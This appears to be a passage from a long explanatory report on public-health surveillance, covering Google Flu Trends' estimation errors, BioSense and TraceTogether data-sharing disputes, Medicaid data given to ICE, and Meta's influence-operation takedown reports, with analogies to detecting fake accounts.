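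Two of the framework's requests address the problems in New York and Denver. A system meant to reassure should be proven able to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out. Evaluators should also describe how the department investigates alarms, since a system's performance depends on this as much as on its statistics. The framework also warns against comparing the smallest outbreaks that two systems can detect without allowing for differences in case definitions, baselines and reporting delays.

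Evaluations since 2020 have generally found syndromic surveillance a useful addition to laboratory reports. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (2024) reviewed 29 studies and concluded that it can work for both early detection and routine monitoring, but 24% of the studies reached no clear finding. In Germany, *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* tested a new definition of gut infection on emergency-room records from 2019 to 2023 and found it valid. The national public health institute adopted the definition in December 2023 because surveillance with it was faster and took less work than laboratory reporting. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (2022) rated several emergency-room systems effective as complements to older methods. In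 one of them, in Westchester County, New York, phone calls from emergency-room staff alerted the county to several unusual events over nine months.

Covid-19 was the largest test of emergency-room surveillance. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (2020) examined emergency visits in 14 counties with early local transmission, including those around Seattle and New York. The share of visits for Covid-like illness didn't rise substantially before February 28, which the paper cites as one sign that the virus had not yet spread widely. But Stoto's simulation would also predict no substantial early rise for a new flu-like disease that arrives in winter, because the first few hundred patients are hard to distinguish from people with ordinary flu.

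## Google Flu Trends: why a search-based estimate went wrong

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. Google launched it for the United States in November 2008, extended it to 29 countries and closed the public site in 2015. During that time, it missed one epidemic and greatly exaggerated another.

The main appeal of Google Flu Trends was its speed. Each week the CDC publishes the share of visits to doctors and clinics that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures come from nearly 3,000 health care providers and appear one to two weeks late, while Google could count searches within about a day.

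### From 50 million searches to 45

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues at Google and the CDC, describes the method. The team took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's share of all searches by week and place. Software then tested each query separately to see how closely its weekly share followed the CDC's flu figures in nine regions. This took 450 million fitted models and used no prior information about which queries were related to flu.

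The team ranked the queries and added them together from the top down, checking how well each total matched weeks they had left out of the fitting. The match was best with 45 queries, all about flu or related subjects such as cold remedies, antibiotics and complications like bronchitis. Queries about high school basketball, which is played in flu season, ranked lower, and the match became much worse after they added query 81, "oscar nominations".

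The final model has one input:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match any of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The team fitted the constants β₀ and β₁ once, to data from 2003 to 2007. Suppose β₁ is 1 and the model's estimate is 2% of visits. If Q doubles, the estimate rises to about 3.9%, whether the extra searches come from sick people or from people who are only worried.

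On 42 later weeks of data that the team had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match in shape. During the winter of 2007–08, the team sent the CDC its estimates every week, one to two weeks ahead of the official reports. Ginsberg and colleagues did not present the system as a replacement for doctors' reports or laboratory tests. They warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates and that a recall of a popular cold medicine could cause a false alert.

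### A missed wave and an exaggerated season

The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic reached the United States in April 2009, five months after Google Flu Trends launched. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the spring wave by adding up how far the share of visits for flu-like illness rose above its baseline each week. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness made up 14.3% of emergency-room visits in the worst week, when Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%.

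People had changed what they searched for. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that queries about flu complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia much less than expected from the number of visits for flu-like illness, though searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures. In September 2009 Google introduced a new model with about 160 queries, most of them about flu itself. Google fitted this model to data that included the spring wave, so it reproduced that wave well nationally, but for New York City it still showed only 28% of the wave's true size.

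The new model's largest errors came in the winter of 2012–13. Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013), in *Google Disease Trends*, gave Google's own account, which includes these figures for the share of visits due to flu-like illness:

| Week starting | CDC | Google Flu Trends | Same model, refitted to data through 2012 | ElasticNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
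| December 30 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| January 6 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| January 13 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| January 20 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Google's estimate kept rising for three weeks after the official figure began to fall. Olson and colleagues found that it overstated the epidemic over the whole season by a factor of 2.7 nationally and 3 in New York City. It also crossed the threshold for the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early.

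These errors were easy to overlook because Google mostly judged the service by correlation. An estimate that is always twice the true figure correlates perfectly with it. In 2012–13, the estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures (an R² of 0.90) but were far too high. Correlation also depends on which weeks the evaluator includes. For the spring of 2009, Cook and colleagues left out the two weeks of heaviest news coverage and found a correlation of 0.29. Olson and colleagues, whose period included those weeks, found a correlation of about 0.95 (an R² of 0.91).

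### A forecast from old CDC reports

A fast estimate is useful only if it is better than what officials could work out from the reports they already have. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, used a very simple forecast for comparison:

flu this week = α + β × (CDC figure from two weeks ago)

Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. A forecast based on the time of year and the CDC's figures from two, three and four weeks earlier was more accurate. In weeks outside the data used for fitting, its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data indicated current flu levels better than Google's estimate did.

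The CDC's figures are incomplete when they first appear, and the agency revises them for weeks. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, objected that most critics had compared Google with the final figures, which nobody had at the time. They used an archive of first releases instead. This narrows the gap, but Google's average squared error was still 2.5 times that of the CDC's first releases, even without the disastrous season of 2012–13. Google's estimates did arrive about a week earlier.

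Google revised the model for 2013–14. The new estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Their average error was 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for the fuller forecast from CDC data, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Why the estimates drifted

One cause was probably overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidents in past data. Ginsberg and colleagues had 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, so many queries could match the flu curve by coincidence or because they were popular in winter. They sensibly tested the model on a season they had held back, but it was another ordinary winter, so the test could not show whether the model followed flu or the time of year. The pandemic was a better test of this because it arrived in spring.

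Google's preferred explanation was media attention. News coverage was heavy in the winter of 2012–13, and New York State declared a public health emergency. Copeland and colleagues concluded that worried people had searched for flu without having it. Google already had software to remove sudden spikes, which usually last three to seven days after a news story, but this surge lasted all season.

Lazer and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause. The errors began in 2011, and the estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012. They added that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic had brought at least as much coverage without similar errors. This comparison is less convincing because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data covering the scare and the pandemic's first months. But the model also ran live during the large autumn wave of 2009 and underestimated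 it.

Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might next look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to search for the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu rose and fell with the errors in Google's flu estimates. Each suggestion a user followed could add to Q without anyone else falling ill. The evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders could not see which queries the model used, but the search changes fit the dates better than news coverage does. Copeland and colleagues did not discuss these changes in their account.

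The model made all these problems worse because it did not weight each query separately, so a surge in one popular query could raise the whole estimate. ElasticNet, the last column in the table, is a type of regression that weights each query separately and drops the least useful ones. It would have cut the January 13 estimate from 10.56% to 5.82%, though Google's engineers chose it after they knew what had gone wrong.

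Finally, people can manipulate a signal if they know that someone is watching it. Political campaigns have done this on Twitter, pushing their candidates up the trending lists that journalists follow. Nobody has shown that this happened to Google Flu Trends, but when the New York Times printed one of the model's queries at launch, Google saw searches for it increase at once. Copeland and colleagues gave this as a reason for keeping the queries secret.

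### What secrecy cost

Secrecy also kept other people from finding the errors. Google never published the 45 queries, and Lazer and colleagues considered the examples it released misleading. When they tried to check the estimates, they found that a file labeled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years held the results of the original 2008 model. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had saved an old copy of the site. Google's main download page and its file of past estimates also gave different figures for the same week in October 2013, 1.405% and 0.328%, supposedly from the same model. The site's feedback form led to a notice that Google could not reply, and the researchers were unable to reach anyone who could explain.

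### Correcting a fast signal with a slow one

If Google Flu Trends' estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, so officials could have used the latest CDC report to measure the error and subtract it from the new estimate.

The figures in the table illustrate the correction. For the week of January 13, Google's estimate was 10.56%. Two weeks earlier, its estimate had been 8.62% and the CDC's figure 4.65%, so Google was 3.97 points too high. Subtracting that excess from 10.56% gives 6.59%. The true figure was 4.52%, so the correction cuts the error from about 6 points to about 2. Repeating the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier would have been even closer, because flu happened to be level that month. An old figure is most misleading when flu is rising or falling quickly, which is when a fast signal is most useful.

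Lazer and colleagues let the data decide how much weight each part should get:

flu this week = α + β₁ × (Google now) + β₂ × (CDC two weeks ago) + β₃ × (Google's error two weeks ago) + β₄ × (Google's error three weeks ago) + an adjustment for the week of the year

In 2013–14, this reduced the average national error from 0.211 to 0.085 points. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across the CDC's ten regions.

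*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes ARGO, a model that combines past CDC figures with individual search terms. It recalculates all the weights every week using only the previous two years of data, so a term's weight shrinks when it stops following flu. On average, the model used 14 of the 100 candidate terms each week. The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean square error) as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating that figure.

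| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Past CDC figures only | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that searches do contain information that old official reports lack. Yang and colleagues calculated these results after the fact, but they gave the model only data from before each week it estimated. ARGO still missed the 2012–13 peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

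Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of both those estimates and official flu counts. This reduced the average squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's estimates to a model based on official flu counts reduced the average error by between 16% and 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

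Google accepted the point, and its 2014–15 model used official CDC data throughout the season. Earlier models had used that data only for the initial fitting, as Stefansen (2014) explained in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. The 2014–15 model was the last, and in August 2015 Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would instead supply search data to the CDC and to researchers at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital.

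Correcting a search-based estimate with slower official data works only if the official data are good. For dengue fever in Brazil, a model that used only searches had the lowest error in most states, and adding official case counts gave no notable improvement, according to *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025). Recent case counts there were badly incomplete, and using the previous week's count as the current estimate considerably understated the disease.

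A more recent approach is to choose better search terms. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a pandemic increases both illness and anxiety, but not always at the same time. Data from a pandemic can therefore help separate searches that track illness from those that track anxiety. They grouped 42 flu-related terms by how their popularity changed during the 2009 pandemic, then used each group to estimate flu in later seasons. In five of six seasons, one group of nine terms gave better estimates than more than 90% of random sets of nine. They also published their list of terms, which Google's engineers did not do in 2008.

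### The same drift on a social media platform

A platform that looks for coordinated fake accounts also measures behavior that its own product shapes. If it starts offering ready-made replies, thousands of genuine users will post identical sentences within minutes of each other, and software that treats identical posts as a sign of coordination will flag them. If the platform's detection staff know about the change, they can note the launch date and calculate a new baseline, but outside researchers see only a sudden rise in apparent coordination. Operators who adapt to detection add to this drift, but product changes would cause it even without them.

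Platforms also lack an equivalent of the CDC's figures, which come from doctors and don't depend on Google. The closest thing is a list of networks that investigators have confirmed, but many of those cases may have begun with the same software that needs checking. As a partial substitute, trained staff could examine a random sample of flagged accounts every month without seeing why the software flagged them. A fall in precision after a product change would then show up within weeks. Random samples are much less useful for finding accounts the software missed. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an operation, staff would have to examine about 10,000 accounts to find one.

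## BioSense and TraceTogether: sharing health data and keeping public trust

Health officials can check a fast signal against slower, better records only if hospitals and local health departments keep supplying those records. In the United States, much of this sharing depends on agreements that a state can decline to expand. BioSense, the CDC's first national syndromic surveillance system, ran into trouble because states thought the agency had bypassed them. In Singapore, the problem was that the government promised to use contact-tracing data only for health, then disclosed that the police could also obtain it.

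### A national feed that went around the states

A 2002 law on bioterrorism directed the federal government to improve early detection, and the CDC started BioSense in November 2003. According to the review *Biosurveillance*, the system collected diagnosis codes from clinics run by the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, pharmacy sales of over-the-counter medicine, and test orders from a national laboratory company. CDC analysts examined the data first, and other public health officials could then read the analysts' summary reports.

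The CDC could get all of this without going through a state health department. It also began asking hospitals for data directly. *Views on increased federal access to state and local National Syndromic Surveillance* (Schmit, Willis and colleagues, 2023) explains that state and local officials resented this, and more so when federal analysts misread local figures.

Their objection was partly legal. The US Constitution leaves most public health powers to the states, and the CDC mainly supports them. The objection was also practical. Hospitals record complaints in different ways, and a festival can fill an emergency room for reasons that only a local analyst would know. If the CDC raised an alarm about a hospital in Ohio, Ohio's staff would have to investigate it and answer questions from the press.

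The CDC began to redesign BioSense in 2010. It put the new version, BioSense 2.0, on servers run by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), which shielded the data from the CDC. The Vermont Department of Health's *BioSense 2.0 Information Sharing and Data Use Agreement* (2013) let the state decide whether, how and with whom to share its totals, and the CDC had no automatic right to them. But the CDC could no longer check the data's quality or give much technical help. In 2014 it moved the records back to its own systems, under the name National Syndromic Surveillance Program, and left the health departments in control of access.

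| | BioSense, from 2003 | BioSense 2.0, redesigned from 2010 | National Syndromic Surveillance Program, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the data | The CDC | ASTHO | The CDC |
| Who controlled access | The CDC | State and local health departments | State and local health departments, through agreements with the CDC |
| Main weakness | The CDC bypassed the states and sometimes misread their data | The CDC could not check quality or help with technical problems | The CDC cannot tell which state a rise comes from without asking |

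### Who may see what

Health departments and the CDC now share control of the records. In each participating department, a site administrator grants access to users and sets the rules for sharing, according to CDC's *BioSense Platform*. The CDC runs the computers. In a privacy filing for the platform that now processes the data, the CDC lists itself, not its contractor, as the owner of what the platform holds. The filing doesn't settle the states' claims, which depend on the agreements they signed.

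Hospitals remove identifying details and the system scrubs the messages again, but patients in small places may still be identifiable. In a county with one emergency room, a neighbor might guess who a patient was from their age, complaint and time of arrival. One state official therefore wanted the CDC to withhold very small counts from anything it publishes.

The main restriction in the data-use agreements is that CDC staff may analyze the data only as totals for the ten regions into which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) divides the country. They need permission to look at a single state. Region 10, for example, contains Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. If visits for some complaint rise there, the CDC cannot tell whether one state has a local outbreak or several states share one, unless it asks each health department in the region separately. The CDC's computers could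 easily show the answer, and only the agreements prevent this. Schmit and colleagues point out that other national systems, including those for notifiable diseases and drug overdoses, give federal staff more detail.

This rule makes alarms less sensitive as well as vaguer. Suppose each of four states expects 100 visits a day for a complaint, and daily counts vary by about the square root of their size, as random counts tend to do. The standard deviation is 10 for one state and 20 for the regional total of 400. If one state has 140 visits and the others have 100 each, that state's count is four standard deviations above normal, but the regional total of 440 is only two above. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the rise would trigger an alarm for the state's analysts but not for the CDC's, who see only the regional total. A platform that gave a government only continent-wide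 totals of suspicious accounts would hide a campaign aimed at one small country in the same way.

### An emergency override and what it cost

The agreements were first severely tested in early 2020. Many health departments gave the CDC more access to track Covid-19, but others did not. The White House task force then asked the CDC for state and local data and received it, without following the consent procedure in the agreements. There was a strong case for this, because a new virus was crossing state lines and asking dozens of busy departments one by one would have taken too long. But officials who had signed the agreements concluded that these did not count in an emergency, even though the system was built for emergencies.

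In September 2021, Schmit and colleagues brought together 21 people, mostly state epidemiologists, to discuss whether the CDC should see more of the states' health data. Fifteen people then rated the possible benefits and concerns from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The top benefit was better cooperation between jurisdictions, at 4.53. The top concern, at 4.60, was that federal officials would share the data or act on it without telling the states, followed by misinterpretation at 4.53 and privacy at 4.47. Participants also worried that people could obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests, and one wanted rules that were "emergency-proof".

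Fourteen of the fifteen rated it very important to involve state and local staff in any federal analysis. This was the most popular of twelve proposed safeguards, and it would address the two greatest concerns, because a state analyst taking part would know about the inquiry and could recognize when a local event, such as a festival, explained the data. The existing agreements already covered nine of the twelve proposals at least in part. They lacked an audit process, standards for removing someone's access, and a clear statement of who is responsible for a breach. So the participants either didn't know what they had signed or no longer trusted the agreements. Fifteen officials chosen for their interest in the subject can't speak for every health department, and federal officials left before the discussion, so the case for wider access probably got less attention.

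### Growth, and a new platform in 2026

Participation has grown despite these disputes. Schmit and colleagues counted 49 states and 71% of emergency departments, and the share of emergency departments is now 85%. The CDC reports that by January 2026 the program had more than 7,500 facilities in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. In 38 states, at least 90% of emergency departments take part, according to CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights*. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a target of 86% nationally and a second territory. State control may have made it easier for reluctant departments to join, but federal payment rules also reward hospitals for reporting electronically, and the figures can't separate the two causes.

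In 2026 the CDC scheduled the program's data processing to move to the One CDC Data Platform (1CDP) between May and the end of summer. The agency built 1CDP on Foundry, a product of the data-analysis company Palantir, to bring many kinds of health data together. The CDC says that the move does not change who can see the data or how the CDC uses it, and that health departments can still negotiate terms through its Core Data Use Agreement. Officials called data stewards decide which datasets each platform user may open, and they track and audit that use, which partly provides the audit process that was missing in 2021.

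The states' position is nonetheless weaker than it was under BioSense 2.0, when the data was on servers that weren't the CDC's. All of the program's data was in 1CDP before the move began, and contractors who develop or maintain the platform may see it as their contracts allow. Combining datasets also makes de-identified records easier to trace to a person, since details that are harmless separately can identify someone together. The data is now protected by rules and audits inside the CDC, and the federal government set aside rules of this kind in 2020.

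### When a government would rather not report

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot take data from a government's computers. It administers the International Health Regulations, binding rules that member states revised in 2005 after decades of poor compliance. The revised rules require governments to report any event that may become an international health emergency, and they also allow the WHO to act on information from unofficial sources.

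Under Articles 9 and 10 of the regulations, the WHO assesses unofficial reports, such as news stories or doctors' messages. Before it acts on a report, it asks the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses the WHO's offer to work together and the danger is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. An unofficial report thus has the same standing as an alarm from an emergency room. According to *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, handling unofficial reports takes a lot of staff time because the first ones usually contain little medical detail and analysts must pick them out of a large volume of rumor.

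Governments can be reluctant to report outbreaks because the news can bring restrictions on travel and trade, and some resisted reporting SARS and the bird flu H5N1. According to an essay on the site BRINK, governments also fear losing control of the data. The essay endorses the complaint that rich countries often ask for data from poorer ones, where new diseases are more likely to emerge, and give little back.

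The record of the verification rule is mixed. In 2009, surveillance in Mexico and the United States identified the new H1N1 virus fairly quickly, and alerts from the CDC and then the WHO set off a worldwide response, according to *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness*. But that success is little evidence of how well the rule works when a government wants to hide an outbreak. The political scientist Frank Smith is more pessimistic in *Malware and Disease*, which compares disease surveillance with cybersecurity. He writes that the WHO could shame governments that fail to report but rarely does, because member states put pressure on it, and that violations continue. Neither source counts the outbreaks the rule missed, because an outbreak that a government hides successfully leaves no record.

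Social media companies have a similar motive to stay silent, because a large influence operation on a platform embarrasses its owner. No international body can demand that a company reply within 24 hours to an outside researcher's report. The WHO's experience suggests that this power would help mainly with companies already inclined to cooperate, unless the body were willing to publish over a company's objection.

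### Singapore's promise about contact tracing

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The phone app, and later a small token for people who preferred one, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, so health officials could warn people exposed to Covid-19. The design protected privacy fairly well. The system didn't record users' locations, stored the encrypted records on the phone or token, and deleted them after 25 days. According to *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), the privacy statement promised to use the data "solely for the purpose of contact tracing". Officials had also said that nobody would look at a user's data unless that user tested positive.

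On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, answered that they could (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce any data for a criminal investigation, and TraceTogether was not exempt. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. The police had already asked for the data in a murder case. Their powers also covered SafeEntry (the national check-in system) and BluePass (a tracing device for migrant workers), according to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

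The minister in charge of the program, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC". In the same speech, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021), he explained that the police could get the data only by requiring a person to hand over the phone or token. He later took full responsibility for the error. If this account is right, nobody set out to deceive users. The people who wrote the promise were thinking about software and health, and a general law already in force made it false from the first day.

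Parliament passed a bill on February 2 that limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape (Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*). The law took effect on March 1. The government also promised that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, whereas a sergeant can order the production of other kinds of data (Tan, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*), and that it would delete the data once the program ended.

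A United Nations expert on privacy cited the affair as an example of "surveillance creep", the gradual spread of a surveillance tool to new uses. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) rejected the label, arguing that the police power predated the app and that the new law only narrowed it. The ministry was right about the law, but people had agreed to carry the device on the original terms, which the new law did not restore.

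Public evidence is weak on whether people used TraceTogether less after learning that police could access its data. Some users limited their use, according to TODAY's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021), and a political scientist expected use to fall, but these reactions are from the first days. Adoption had risen from about 40% of the population in September 2020 to 78% when the news broke, according to The Cyber Post. By then, the government had tied the next stage of reopening to 70% adoption and announced that people would need the app or token to enter public places, so later adoption figures would mostly measure compliance. The figures also count everyone who downloaded the app or collected a token, whether or not they use it. A better measure would be the number of contacts recorded by an average infected person's device before and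 after January 4.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

The United States government made a similar promise about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which holds the addresses of tens of millions of people. Before 2025 the government told applicants that it would use their information only to decide whether they qualified, and not for immigration enforcement (CHLPI (2026)). In June 2025 the immigration agency ICE began formally requesting Medicaid data. California and 19 other states sued on July 1, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing because the agencies had not explained their change of policy.

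They then published an explanation, and Chhabria partly accepted it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) allows ICE to receive the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. The judge relied on a statute that requires the government to give immigration authorities, on request, information about the identity and location of noncitizens in "any records kept by any department" of the government. The order blocks the sharing of all other data from the 22 plaintiff states, including medical records and data on citizens, and it forbids sharing where officials can't separate the permitted data from the rest.

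Officials exceeded these limits. In January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including people in the country legally, and another file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, which runs an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but the Medicaid agency then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted that copy, searched further, and found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that ICE could not be sure of finding every version. Palantir confirmed that it had deleted its copy.

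On September 3, 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, and told the two sides to work out protection for others in the country lawfully but temporarily (Becker's, in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). The Economic Policy Institute, in *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, warned that fear may keep immigrants and their citizen relatives from seeking care. This is plausible, and it would also make emergency-room counts less complete, since they omit people who stay home.

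In both countries, a health agency told people that the authorities would not have access to their data, but a general law allowed it. Singapore's parliament set limits on that access within two months, while in the United States a judge has been setting them case by case. The American case also shows that a disclosure is hard to undo, because a file that has left the health agency can be copied before a court orders its deletion.

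The dispute concerns insurance records, and the court made no findings about emergency-room surveillance. But the CDC belongs to HHS, and the statute applies to records at any federal agency. The best protection for syndromic data is that the CDC never receives names, so it cannot hand them over. A shared list of suspected fake accounts would lack this protection, because investigators need to know which accounts they are examining. If the list came from the detector in the earlier example, which had a precision of 8%, it would contain about eleven innocent accounts for every one from an influence operation, and police or immigration officers could ask for all of them.

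### Why disease reports go to governments and malware reports mostly don't

*Malware and Disease* bears on who should receive reports of influence operations. Drawing on archives and more than a dozen interviews, Smith found that surveillance of malicious software and surveillance of infectious disease look very different in the United States, even though the two threats pose similar problems. Both can spread through a network of strangers and stay hidden for a while, and defenders against both need to collect reports, analyze them and warn others. The difference suggests that the nature of a threat does not determine how people organize surveillance of it.

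Doctors must report certain diseases to state health departments, which voluntarily pass the reports to the CDC. This arrangement came out of bargaining. Around 1900 many private doctors opposed reporting tuberculosis and venereal disease because they saw it as unpaid work and a threat to their authority. Health officials won them over by agreeing to leave treatment to private doctors. The CDC, founded in 1946, had rivals inside the federal government and survived partly by making itself useful to the states.

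Cybersecurity developed without a central authority after November 1988, when a program called the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the 60,000 to 80,000 computers on the internet. The Defense Department's research agency paid for a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, but gave it no authority over other organizations and encouraged them to set up their own teams. Proposals for a central body in 1989, 1991 and 1997 failed. In 1998 President Bill Clinton called for a single private center modeled partly on the CDC, but industry built at least 19, one for each sector.

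One result is that the teams lack common definitions. Epidemiologists mostly agree on what counts as a case of a disease, while security companies name and count the same malware differently, so their totals can't be compared. The internet made sharing almost free, yet companies and response teams still share little, so better software may not solve the problem. Investigators who traced computers infected by the Conficker worm, for example, often did not tell the owners.

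Smith attributes the difference mainly to timing. The CDC dates from the 1940s, when Americans were willing to build government agencies, while internet security took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, when both parties wanted to cut them. Private ownership of most computers and networks does not by itself explain why companies keep the reports, since private doctors and hospitals also hold most of the information on disease, and the law requires them to report it. Smith did not measure which system works better, and notes only that complaints about cybersecurity suggest public health may have the advantage.

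The search for influence operations has mostly followed the cybersecurity pattern. Each company looks for operations on its own services, decides what to publish and uses its own definitions, as Meta does with coordinated inauthentic behavior. A legislature could change this by requiring companies to report confirmed operations to a public body in a common format, as doctors report measles. It would then have to decide what that body is forbidden to do with the reports, as American states did with doctors' reports a century ago.

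## Meta's takedown reports and published error rates

Meta publishes takedown reports, which describe the networks of deceptive accounts its investigators caught, and enforcement statistics, which estimate what share of its post removals are mistakes. It does not publish two figures that an epidemiologist would want, the share of influence operations it misses and the share of accounts in its takedowns that belonged to innocent people.

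### From a lead to a takedown

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) gives account counts for twelve networks of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, hosts a copy, and the copy's figures for one Iranian network match those in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The case summaries show roughly how an investigation runs.

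A takedown starts with a lead, which can come from inside or outside Meta. Meta's staff found the Iranian network through an internal investigation, and an Israeli one while looking into suspected coordination in the region. OpenAI shared information that led Meta to a Russian network built around an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute.

Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. Meta relies on behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of the links between accounts. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary, operators took dormant Pages, some of them created months earlier, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one group of accounts posted identical text within moments of each other. Operators know that investigators look for such links. One Iranian network kept separate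 staff and devices for each of its media brands, which would make it harder for investigators to connect the brands.

The next step is attribution, and Meta's confidence varies. It attributes the Armenian network directly to ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government. For a network in France and Spain, it found links to foreign freelancers who were "likely" working for Russians. Attributions can also change. In December 2025, Meta announced that it now attributed the long-running operation Endless Mayfly to Iran's International Union of Virtual Media, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

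Meta then removes the network's accounts, Pages, Groups and ads, and uses software and staff to watch for the same operators coming back. It posts technical traces of the operation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that other companies and researchers can search for them. A spokesperson told Axios that Meta also gave US law enforcement information about the Iranian network, which targeted Americans.

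New York's health department also started with a weak sign and then searched more widely. But the department counted all 236 of its alarms for stomach illness, including those that came to nothing. Meta's report describes only investigations that ended in a removal. Without a count of the leads that investigators dropped, nobody outside the company can calculate how often a lead turns out to be right.

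### Doppelganger changes its methods

The Russian operation Doppelganger has been the most persistent that Meta tracks. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Department of Justice has also linked its early infrastructure to ANO Dialog. Doppelganger works across the internet and uses many websites that imitate real ones, which it constantly replaces.

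By late 2024 its activity on Meta's platforms had become crude. It ran many ads that were just a few words over a picture, with no link to a website and no attempt to build a following. Most targeted France, Germany and Israel. Meta's software usually blocked them before anyone saw them.

After its unexplained pause in early 2026 and its campaign in Hungary, the operation resumed targeting France and Germany in late May, but not Israel. The organizations behind it had meanwhile started smaller campaigns. One had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and about 1,300 accounts followed its Pages. It promoted invented news brands such as "Pulse NWS Media" to readers in the European Union and Ukraine. Its ads sent people through a chain of redirects and restricted the material to certain locations, as Doppelganger had done in 2023 and 2024.

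Meta credits its own defenses with forcing this change and lowering the quality of the campaigns. That is plausible, since operators whose ads never appear have a reason to try something else, but a new contract, a smaller budget or the Hungarian election could also explain the changes. Meta acknowledges in its report that disruption usually displaces such operations rather than ending them.

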